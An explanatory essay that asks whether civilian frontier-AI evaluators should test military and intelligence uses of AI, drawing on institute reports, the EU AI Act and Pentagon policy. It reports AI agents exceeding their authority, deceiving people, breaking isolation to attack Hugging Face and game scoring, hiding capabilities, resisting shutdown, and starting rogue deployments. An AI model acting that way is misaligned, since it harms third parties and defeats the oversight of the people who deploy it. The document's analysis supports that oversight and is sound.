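# Whether civilian frontier AI evaluators should assess military and intelligence applications

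## What civilian evaluators test now, and what assessing military use could mean

Frontier AI evaluation is the testing of the most capable general-purpose AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write, program, summarise and plan across many subjects. Government institutes and a handful of private organisations have built up the practice since 2023, mostly out of concern that such models could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, or could escape their operators' control. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use many of the same models, but the civilian bodies that test them rarely examine how they behave in military or intelligence use. People disagree about whether they should, partly because they mean quite different things by "assessing military use".

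### Who tests, and how

The oldest government institute is the UK's, which began as a taskforce in April 2023, became the AI Safety Institute, and took the name AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the latest name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The risks he named were misuses of AI rather than defence uses, namely chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute has tested more than 30 models, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists the main areas as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

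Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department relaunched it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents about its work use the older abbreviation, CAISI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

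CAISI is civilian in that it sits in a civilian department, but its distance from the security side of government is less certain. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The same month, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI efforts.

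Private organisations do much of the testing. METR, a non-profit in California, measures how long and difficult a task a model can finish on its own. Apollo Research, in London, looks for scheming, in which a model pursues goals its operators do not share while hiding those goals or its abilities. Developers also test their own models before release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a document describing how the company will manage risks as its models improve. In China, state-backed institutes, universities and company laboratories all do such work. One of them, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, helped lead a report whose treatment of military AI is discussed below.

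These bodies run two broad kinds of test. A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed. The UK AI Security Institute keeps two private question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, that cover general knowledge, experimental design and laboratory technique. People with a doctorate in biology average 40 to 50 per cent on the biology set. A model first beat that average in 2024, and later models have scored far higher. The score measures what a model knows and doesn't show how it would use that knowledge.

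A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when it has a job and some freedom in how to do it. CAISI has published research on agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) that cheat on standardised tests to get a higher score. Knowing how to cheat is a capability, but doing so when the task was to solve a problem honestly is a behaviour. Customers who use the agent will care about that behaviour whether or not anyone hostile is involved.

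Evaluators get these results in several ways. Besides automated question sets, Kore and Dhawan list red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to make it misbehave, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a dangerous task with a model's help. The British institute does not certify any model as safe, and nobody else has a recognised way of doing so. Bengio and colleagues say models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes behaviour tests in particular harder to trust.

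### Four levels of assessment

How these tests would apply to an army or an intelligence agency depends on whether the evaluator is testing a model or a system. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues, illustrates the distinction with GPT-4, which was a model, and ChatGPT, the application built around it, which was a system. The same distinction applies in military procurement. A developer supplies a shared model, with or without changes, to both commercial and state customers. The armed forces then add their own fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of data), instructions, tools, data, permissions and users to produce the deployed system.

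With that distinction in hand, four levels of assessment come apart.

- Level 1 asks what a model could do in hostile hands. The British biology questions are an example: they help to show whether a terrorist group or an enemy state could get useful laboratory advice.
- Level 2 asks how the shared model behaves on unclassified tasks that resemble military or intelligence work. An evaluator might write an invented border crisis from public material, make the model an adviser to one side, and count how often it recommends an attack when the evidence is thin.
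- Level 3 asks how the deployed, classified system behaves. Suppose that an air force has fine-tuned the model on secret reports and connected it to a database of possible targets. A tester at this level would sit at the real interface, or an exact copy, and check whether the system flags a doubtful identification or passes it on as certain.
- Level 4 asks whether a given use is lawful or wise. Whether an army should let a model propose targets in a crowded city at all is a question of this sort.

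The levels differ in what an evaluator needs. Level 1 requires nothing from the armed forces, except perhaps advice on which skills would be dangerous. Level 2 requires access to the shared model and someone who knows the daily work of a staff officer or an analyst. Level 3 requires the agency's consent, however skilled the evaluator, because the system is secret. Level 4 is ultimately not a technical question, but a commander or minister would need test results to answer it well.

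The distinction between level 2 and level 3 matters. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, have warned that small changes to a product built on a general-purpose model can change its behaviour unpredictably. Kore and Dhawan quote this warning as a weakness of civilian evaluation in general. If it is right, a good result for the shared model on an invented crisis gives some evidence about the classified version, but that evidence is far from conclusive, and how strong it is remains an empirical question.

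The parties also often misunderstand each other because they have different levels in mind. Someone who wants METR to "test military AI" may mean testing models on invented crises, while a defence official may think they want access to a targeting system. The official can have excellent reasons for refusing that access, even though the other person never asked for it.

### Most "national security testing" concerns hostile users

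Both government institutes describe their work in terms of national security. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, describes tests in "domains critical to national security and public safety". These tests are about protecting the country from people who would misuse a model, so they belong to level 1. For the most part, they do not check the models that soldiers and spies use.

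CAISI's task, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may pose risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The wording has hardly changed since the centre's founding, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* of June 2025 contains the same list. In slides for an advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) described CAISI's national security evaluations as assessments of "dual-use capabilities in cyber, chemical, and biological domains", meaning capabilities that serve peaceful and harmful ends equally well.

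Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or absent safeguards, and CAISI's agreements waive the terms of service so that its staff can try to break any remaining safeguards. This access, too, is better suited to finding the worst that a determined attacker could extract than to finding out how a model treats a legitimate user who has given it an ambiguous order.

CAISI convenes the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, whose members include the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. NIST's November 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, lists testing domains from nuclear and biological security to "conventional military capabilities",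 and that last phrase suggests a wider remit. But the announcement gives the purpose as keeping America's lead in AI and preventing adversaries from misusing American innovation. Given that purpose, a test of conventional military capability would check whether a model could help an adversary's military. The March 2026 slides list three goals for the taskforce. One is to send findings to the national security community for use in its own missions, but none is to test the systems that community runs.

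British practice looks much the same. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute posted a study on its blog of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools gives less protection than hoped. This is useful to know, and the concern is again an outsider.

There are some exceptions. CAISI also looks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and other covert malicious behaviour in the AI systems of adversary states, where the danger is that the model acts against its user. CAISI has also built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and measured how easily an attacker can hijack an AI agent working in it by planting instructions in the material it reads. Replacing the office files with the message traffic of an invented headquarters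 would make this a level 2 test.

So the claim that civilian testing stays at level 1 holds for what the institutes call national security testing, but it fits their work as a whole less well. Evaluators also study autonomy, alignment (whether a model's conduct matches its developers' intentions) and cheating, and those results are relevant to any user's model, including the military's. CAISI's remit includes developing evaluation methods and conducting evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and its May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments. Both provisions leave room for testing beyond level 1, but neither specifies that tests should examine the state's own use.

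### How the exclusion is written down

The boundary is explicit in three prominent documents, though its wording differs in ways that matter. The gap could still be a habit that formed because young institutes started with what frightened them most.

The most consequential of these is the EU AI Act, a law that sets duties for those who sell and use AI in the European Union. It contains a national-security exemption, a clause that takes military, defence or intelligence uses out of a civilian regime. Under *Article 2*, paragraph 3, the Act does not apply to AI systems that a company sells or a body uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether that entity is a private contractor or a ministry. The same paragraph exempts systems outside the Union's market whose output is used in the Union only for those purposes, and it preserves the member states' powers over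 national security. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but did not change this paragraph.

The word "exclusively" matters because the models of interest have more than one kind of use. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory statements that precede the law's articles, covers these mixed cases. If a company sells the same document-analysis system to hospitals and to a defence ministry, the system falls under the Act because it has a civilian purpose as well as a military one, and the company must comply. The ministry's own use stays outside the Act. If the company had built the system only for hospitals and an army later adopted it, with or without modification, the army's use would also be outside. Conversely, a military system comes under the Act if a police force or an aid agency takes it over, and the new user should make sure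 that it complies.

Because the Act's requirements depend on how a system is used, the same system can be subject to them in a hospital but exempt in a military headquarters. This is a coherent way to write a statute, and the recital's reasons for it concern national competence and international law. But it means that nothing in the Act obliges anyone to check how a system behaves once the military is using it.

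The exemption in paragraph 3 names only AI systems, whereas paragraphs 6 and 8 of the same article, on research and development, refer to "AI systems or AI models". The Act also places duties on those who market general-purpose models, including evaluation for the most powerful ones. Read literally, the exemption therefore does not release a developer from its duties for a shared model merely because one of its customers is an army. It is less clear whether those duties would apply to a model supplied only to a defence ministry, because the first sentence of paragraph 3 firmly protects national competence. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, also points out that national security, which is exempt, is difficult to separate from public security, which is not. For example, the work of a police counterterrorism unit involves both.

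The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a Chinese-led document, is more candid than the law. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing institute led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, the British Standards Institution and the French organisation SaferAI. The document defines frontier AI broadly, including agents, groups of agents and "embodied" systems such as robots and vehicles. It sorts the risks into five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, effects on society and thought, and catastrophic risks, which include loss of control over highly autonomous systems.

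The report's scope statement recognises that military applications bring safety and security risks and calls them "an important part of AI safety governance", but adds that "this report does not examine frontier AI in military settings". The only reason it gives is its research focus. A group with members from Beijing, Cambridge and Munich would understandably prefer not to discuss one another's militaries, and the report might not exist if they had insisted on doing so. Still, its definition of safety evaluation, as an assessment of a system's capabilities, vulnerabilities and potential impacts, does not exclude military systems. The report presents the exclusion as a choice of scope, not as a finding that civilian methods would fail in military settings.

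The *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 30 countries and international organisations contribute advisers, has changed its wording over time. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and the full 2025 edition both had an explicit exclusion for narrow AI, which performs one specialised task. The 2025 edition gives lethal autonomous weapons as an example of narrow AI's military applications and notes that such topics "are covered in other fora and are outside the scope of this report". This division of labour was reasonable while military AI meant specialised systems such as a missile's target recogniser and general-purpose AI meant chatbots, but it did not address the use of a chatbot's underlying model in a military headquarters.

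The 2026 edition has no such sentence in its scope statement or introduction. It covers general-purpose AI, including versions adapted to a special field, and concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of capability. A language model that helps an intelligence analyst fits that description, but neither the scope statement nor the list of contents names military use. The risks listed in the contents are malicious use, malfunctions such as unreliability and loss of control, and systemic effects on work and human autonomy. So, unlike the Chinese-led report, the 2026 scope statement should not be cited as a military exclusion.

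### The state's own testing, and secrecy

Armed forces test military AI through their own process, called test and evaluation (T&E), which checks that a system works, is safe and suits its mission, both before and after they field it. Developmental testing compares the system with its specification, such as whether a radio reaches its stated range or whether software tells a truck from a tank as often as the contract requires. Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can do their job with the system in realistic conditions. Testers test the system again when its software changes or users report faults. T&E starts from a written purpose, whereas frontier evaluators usually start from a harm they fear. General-purpose models fit T&E poorly because no one can write down everything they are for. The 2025 international report lists that breadth of use among the features that make their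 risks hard to manage.

Security classification restricts who can evaluate military and intelligence AI systems. States classify information by the damage its release could do; the United States uses the levels Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. To see classified information, a person needs a clearance for its level and a need to know the particular matter, and usually has to work on a separate network in an approved building. Besides the data, the system's instructions, tools, permitted uses and test results may all be classified. An outside evaluator without a clearance cannot begin the work, and one with a clearance may be unable to publish any of it.

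Some think civilian evaluators should also assess military and intelligence uses of AI, because failures there could do exceptional harm and the state should not be the only judge of its own systems. Others would leave this to defence and intelligence testers, who have security clearances, know the missions and are accountable for the results. A third group thinks frontier evaluations are the wrong tool for weapons and intelligence, because the risk depends more on the particular system, who operates it and how they use it than on anything a test of a general-purpose model can measure.

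## The case for assessing military use: the harm a failure could do

The argument for bringing military and intelligence use under civilian evaluation began as a complaint that military AI was being left out. On 30 April 2024, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center pointed out in the Financial Times that Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada had all announced AI safety institutes, but that none of them governed military AI. In the article, which Today in the Markets carries as *Military is the missing word in AI safety discussions*, Schaake asked "how meaningful political discussions of AI safety are, if they don't cover military uses". Her main example was Lavender, a program that, according to the Israeli magazine +972, identified tens of thousands of people in Gaza as targets. The Israeli military denies parts of that account.

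Defense Priorities, an American think tank, also objected that the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 had left out military uses, and AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* calls the AI safety conversation "silent on arguably the most high-stake risks". Some of this criticism is now out of date. In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, which AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) took as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI in defence. The rules changed less, and Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) found that the most wide-ranging civil frameworks still had carve-outs for military use.

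Schaake wanted law more than testing. In GZERO Media's *AI and war* (2024), she asked for "binding rules on military uses of AI". The two most detailed technical versions of the argument, discussed below, include testing, but by governments' own staff. All three support the view that a military failure could be terrible, but it takes a further argument to show that a civilian evaluator should look for it.

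### What a scheming model could do to its military users

Apollo Research gave the complaint a technical basis in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), which starts from two principles that the Pentagon already applies to AI. A system should be reliable, doing what its designers built it to do and nothing undesirable. It should also be governable, so that the people who deploy it can disengage it or switch it off when it misbehaves. A scheming model is unreliable because it pursues something other than its task, and ungovernable because it conceals this, so its operators do not know that they need to switch it off.

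According to the memorandum, a model used by a government could misstate facts to an intelligence officer, or pass confidential military data to the press or to company staff who lack clearances. It could also hide a dangerous cyber capability during testing, or blackmail its users to avoid a shutdown. Researchers have seen some of this behavior in controlled simulations, where models tried to sabotage their shutdown mechanisms, copy themselves to what appeared to be outside servers, and blackmail the people in charge of them.

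One danger specific to state customers is that a model can work against the agency that bought it by following its developer's rules. Developers train their models to follow a written code of conduct, which may require a model to protect privacy or refuse help with severe harm. Intelligence gathering, offensive cyber operations and weapons research can all look like violations of such a code, so a model following it might, for instance, secretly report the agency's conduct. Some people would not consider every such leak harmful, but an agency cannot rely on a system without knowing what information it will disclose.

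Pistillo and Stix accept that scheming in current models may not pose imminent dangers. Most of the evidence they cite comes from tests in which researchers gave the model a goal at odds with its operators' wishes. They say the evidence that models scheme without being given such a goal is preliminary.

### Why the setting could make a failure worse

The case does not depend on scheming. Models also make plain mistakes, and they sometimes pursue an assigned task by means that nobody authorised. The argument is that a military setting aggravates all of these faults, for five reasons:

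1. Military and intelligence systems receive wide permissions over networks, data and weapons.
2. Their output feeds decisions to kill, or decisions that could start or widen a conflict.
3. Their users work under time pressure and have little chance to check them.
4. Developers may reduce the models' refusals so that the models will help with military tasks.
5. The failures stay secret, so outsiders can neither learn from them nor press for a correction.

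Where all five premises hold, loss of control (an AI system acting against its operators' intentions when they cannot readily stop or correct it) becomes more likely and more harmful. Wide permissions and haste make the system hard to stop in time, and secrecy makes it hard to correct afterwards.

The evidence on permissions is good, though much of it concerns plans. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) uses documents obtained by The Intercept to describe a US Army programme for agents that hack the country's adversaries. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) quotes the project's own page, according to which the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". The design also calls for the agent to report back to the Army as little as possible. It is unclear whether a working tool exists. For defence, an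 Army task force has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

Help Net Security describes a Pentagon project called Agent Network, which develops and tests AI agents for work from campaign planning to the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that patrols a tense border, mistakes warning shots for an attack, and returns fire or recommends doing so. The paper counts advisory systems among those that need special oversight, even when a human makes the final decision. It also stresses that AI can be brittle, meaning that its performance can fall sharply in unfamiliar conditions. A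 system trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may perform badly in the tropics, and its operators may not notice.

Haste is official policy, at least in the United States. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," said Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite research in which users often deferred to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure or when it was unclear who had authority to intervene.

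The premise about refusals has the least public evidence. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for prototype capabilities. Pistillo and Stix report that these include models fine-tuned on the Pentagon's own data for classified environments. A model that will not discuss weapons is of little use to a weapons officer, so some loosening of refusals is plausible, but the agreements do not show how much. Loosening refusals removes one of several safeguards, and does not necessarily make a model more likely to exceed its orders.

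Secrecy is the easiest premise to accept. Pistillo and Stix expect that models built for classified use will probably never be released to the public, so they miss the outside scrutiny that some commercial models receive before release, and independent researchers cannot examine them afterwards.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In two incidents in July 2026 that began as tests, agents acted outside their authority and their actions reached real people and organisations. These incidents make it harder to argue, as a sceptic could until recently, that agents do this only in contrived experiments.

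AISI caused one of them itself. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers a cyber security exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived a real person in the attempt. That person refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

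Nine of the 43 runs involving Mythos 5, about one in five, contained unsanctioned actions. That rate can't be applied to a military headquarters. Most of the actions were connected, and some agents built on what earlier ones had left. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access, and in a number of runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. It is unclear how well the agents understood that their actions were real. Still, some agents behaved this way even when their instructions would have let them finish the task properly, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

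The other incident was much larger. OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation with agents that it meant to keep apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them, and agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Many had been given impossible tasks.

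Some findings weaken this case. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his summary of the same inquiry, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a running list, includes 25 cases that combine overreach with deception. The agent did not effectively disable its monitors or erase the evidence in any of them, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. An army that watched its agents closely would therefore have a good chance of noticing trouble, though perhaps not before the agent had acted.

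The two July incidents, neither of which involved a military system, show that capable agents with broad access can exceed their authority without a hostile person directing them. AISI similarly warns of harm from agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting", a description that would fit a military network.

One case has been reported from inside the Pentagon, but it is disputed. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) reports, citing a WIRED investigation, that a contractor gave a personal coding agent administrative access to an unclassified system used by several intelligence agencies. The agent reportedly ran there for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. If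 the report is right, the contractor's carelessness mattered as much as the agent's behavior, and the case suggests that such a lapse can go unnoticed for weeks.

### Isolation, command and human approval

Defence officials could reply that armed forces have barriers that a software company lacks, the most physical of which is the isolated network. The Pentagon's systems for secret and top-secret material have no connection to outside networks, so an agent on one of them could not do what the AISI agents did on the open internet.

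Isolation is a good reply to the fear that a model might copy itself elsewhere or leak to the press, but a weaker one to other failures. A bad recommendation can still reach a commander on the same network. Software also has to get onto the isolated network, and RBC-Ukraine's *Claude з правами адміна*, also drawing on WIRED, says that new tools often go through testing on the unclassified network first. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker whom IBTimes UK quotes, warns that malicious code could behave normally there and differently after the transfer. The Pentagon's own cyber defence commander has also warned about the general state of its networks, as *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) reports. The Army wants its attack agents to work in isolated environments, which implies that it thinks an adversary's isolation can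 be breached.

Another reply is that the chain of command guards against errors, because several people handle an order before anyone acts on it and each is answerable for their part. This does protect against an isolated error. It protects less when the same model has drafted the field report, the staff summary and the list of options, because the officers at each stage may then be checking one of the model's outputs against another. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that institutions can pressure people not to challenge flawed AI output.

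Human approval is another barrier, and the AISI incident is evidence that it can work, since an alert human stopped the most serious attempt. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, and that person had the time and the inclination to be suspicious of a stranger's code. A duty officer with a few minutes to respond to a possible missile launch has neither, and may have come to trust the system after months of good advice. Approval also guards only against failures by systems that have to request it, and the Army plans for its attack agents to do so as little as possible. The barriers therefore make some failures much less likely, particularly escape and leakage, but do much less about bad advice or agents with permission to act alone.

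### Are these the highest stakes?

Advocates often say that military use carries the highest stakes of all, which is hard to defend as a general claim because a lot of military use is office work. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a tool that cuts the preparation of a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, and a chatbot that tells Army recruiters which waiver an applicant needs, where a failure would lead a recruit to fill in the wrong form. How dangerous a system is depends on its permissions and the decisions it feeds, and neither can be reliably inferred from who the customer is.

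The claim is more plausible for a few systems, especially any that could influence the use of nuclear weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call nuclear command the clearest red line and would ban AI from launch decisions even with human oversight. Failures in other uses of AI could still do comparable harm.

One is AI research inside the laboratories. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge. This would matter because, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter Secure AI Now, the agents have broad permissions over the research that will produce the next generation of models.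 A hidden fault introduced there could spread to every later customer, including armies. The newsletter also reports METR's caveat that the agents could not have kept a rogue deployment going against a serious investigation. In June 2026, Apollo Research followed its 2025 memorandum on national security with a threat map of how AI research could lead to loss of control.

Critical infrastructure is another candidate for assessment. A failure in an electricity grid or a water system could harm very large numbers of people, and a small water company has far fewer testing staff than an army. Military and infrastructure uses also overlap. Experts warned in The Intercept that the Army's attack agents might pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on the way to a target.

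Nobody has measured these dangers on a common scale, and probably nobody could. Some military systems belong near the top of any sensible list of dangers, but an evaluator with a few dozen staff cannot decide where to assign them on that basis alone.

### From stakes to priorities

To decide that, an evaluator needs a rule that counts more than harm. A simple one, which is ordinary expected-value reasoning and not a formula from any of these writers, is:

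**priority = chance of failure × harm × chance that testing changes the outcome ÷ cost of testing**

Pistillo and Stix come close to the first half of it when they propose that the failure rate an agency will accept should depend on how sensitive the use is, and could be zero for warfighting. The second half is about what a test would achieve.

Consider an adviser that summarises intelligence for a military headquarters and suggests responses, and a coding agent that a developer sells to thousands of companies. A civilian evaluator could test the military adviser in its classified form (level 3 in the scheme above) or the underlying shared model on invented crises (level 2). All the figures in this table are illustrative, and harm and cost are in arbitrary units.

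| | Military adviser, as deployed (level 3) | Military adviser, shared model only (level 2) | Commercial coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious failure in a year | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Harm if it happens | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Chance that testing changes the outcome | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| Cost of testing | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Priority** | **2.5** | **15** | **10** |

The military adviser has the higher expected harm (the product of the first two rows), at 200 against 50. The classified test still ranks last because it is less likely to change the outcome. If a civilian evaluator has a one in five chance of getting access to the classified system, an even chance of finding the fault, and an even chance of persuading the agency to fix it, the test has a 5 per cent chance of changing the outcome. That chance would have to reach 20 per cent for the classified test to match the commercial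 one.

Testing the shared model does not require the agency's permission. For this test, the example assumes a 50 per cent chance of finding the fault, a 50 per cent chance of getting it fixed, and a 60 per cent chance that the military version has the same fault, which gives a combined chance of 15 per cent. If military fine-tuning and tools changed the model so much that the chance of the military version sharing the fault fell below 40 per cent, the commercial agent would rank first again.

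Someone who fears nuclear war could fairly object that 10,000 is far too low a figure for harm. If it were a thousand times higher, both military tests would outrank the commercial one by a wide margin, unless the evaluator had no chance of making a difference. The figure for the downside of testing may also be too low, since the AISI incident showed that a test can endanger people outside it.

The same calculation is relevant to who should do the testing. If the ministry's own testers examined the classified adviser, access would be certain, and the priority of that test would rise from 2.5 to 12.5 with the other assumptions unchanged. This assumes they are as likely as an outsider to find the fault and get it fixed.

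## The case for leaving it to defence and intelligence testers

A ministry's own testers do not have to persuade it to give them access. People who want the armed forces and intelligence agencies to keep this testing to themselves also make two stronger claims. They say that the state has the right to judge these systems because it answers for what they do, and that its testers judge them better because they know what the systems are for. The first claim is a matter of law and political principle, while the second depends on how the testers work in practice, about which there is now some public evidence, most of it American.

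### Responsibility and knowledge of the mission

If an air strike hits a hospital, the officer who ordered it may face an inquiry or a court martial, the minister has to explain it to the legislature, and voters can remove the government. An evaluation institute's approval of the software would not free the officer, the minister or the government from blame. Defenders of internal testing conclude that the people who take the blame should decide how much risk to run. An institute that could stop an army from using a system would have power over operations without answering for a lost battle, or for soldiers who died because it had blocked a warning tool.

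This is a good argument against giving outsiders a veto, but a weaker one against letting them examine the systems. Auditors already examine the armed forces' work without the power to overrule them. Whoever is responsible for a decision should make it, but that doesn't determine who may supply the evidence. A minister might want a second opinion, since the officials who bought a system have an interest in its success.

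A more technical argument is that whether a test result is good or bad depends on the mission. A model that misses one vehicle in twenty when sorting drone footage would greatly help analysts who otherwise have time for only a tenth of the footage, but the same miss rate could be fatal in a system that warns a convoy of an ambush. Military users also need some behaviour that a civilian evaluator would record as dangerous. An intelligence officer may want a convincing false radio message to mislead an enemy, and a cyber unit may want a working attack. To grade the results, a tester has to know the unit's orders on the use of force, the quality of its data and what its staff would do without the tool.

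Insiders may also have the better motive to test well, because soldiers suffer when their equipment fails. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), thinks that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". This argument holds best for faults the user notices, such as a target recogniser that keeps mistaking rocks for trucks, and less well for faults that mainly hurt other people, that appear once in a thousand crises, or that the model hides. Knowing the mission also isn't enough to detect scheming, a skill frontier evaluators have spent years developing. The argument from the mission is therefore a strong reason to have insiders test the deployed system (level 3), but a much weaker reason to have them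 test the shared model (level 2).

Outside review could also do harm by delaying deployment. Emil Michael of the Pentagon believes the department has historically deployed too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. If he is right, each month of delay does harm that won't appear in any list of AI incidents, because the harm lies in what the military failed to do without the AI.

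Leaks are another worry. A thorough test produces a list of the conditions in which a system fails, and that list would be very valuable to an enemy. Level 2 tests, which use only public material, avoid most of this danger. But if an institute reported that a certain model gives poor advice when reports conflict, an enemy who knew that an army used the model could feed the army conflicting reports.

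Advice can also become a veto in practice. A bad result from a respected institute might lead legislators to cut a programme's funding, whatever the institute intended. But legislators are entitled to do that, and an internal test report could have the same effect if it reached them.

Even some who want tighter limits on AI would leave the judgement inside the defence department. An amendment to the US defence bill, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would have the Secretary of Defense determine which AI systems pose "an unacceptable risk to human control", for instance by resisting shutdown.

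### The legal root in Europe

The EU AI Act's exemption for military and national-security use rests on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The article obliges the Union to respect the essential functions of its member states, and adds that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". An ordinary EU law cannot override a treaty, so the legislators who wrote the Act could not simply have decided to regulate armies.

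The Court of Justice of the European Union has read the article more narrowly than some governments wanted. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the retention of phone and internet records, it rejected the argument by France and others that EU privacy law did not apply because the purpose was national security. The court held that EU law governs what private companies do when a state orders them to process data, while national law governs cases where the state's own services act directly and put no duty on a company. The case was not about AI, but by analogy the Union has a stronger legal basis for requiring a developer to test a shared model than it would have for asking to see a ministry's version.

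Article 4(2) also gives no grounds for objecting to a national civilian evaluator, because it divides power between the Union and its members, not between the civilian and military offices of one state. France could put a civilian institute in charge of testing its army's AI without breaching the treaty. Britain has left the Union, so the treaty does not bind it.

### The American position

In the United States the question is mostly one of policy, which currently favours moving faster. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, signed a strategy memorandum for the department, now also called the Department of War (2026). Its central claim about risk is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define "alignment", which could refer to how the models behave or to agreement among the department's offices.

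The strategy turns this claim into orders:

- The department must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a primary criterion in buying them.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers", a list that includes test and evaluation (T&E) and certification alongside contracting and hiring.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.
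- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", and the department must use models free from developers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

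The strategy still calls for testing, through continuous field experiments with feedback from operators within days. A defender could say that this finds more real faults than a long trial on a range, and for many office tools that is probably right. But field experiments are a poor way to find rare failures, because a few weeks of ordinary use may never produce the kind of crisis in which an AI adviser would fail.

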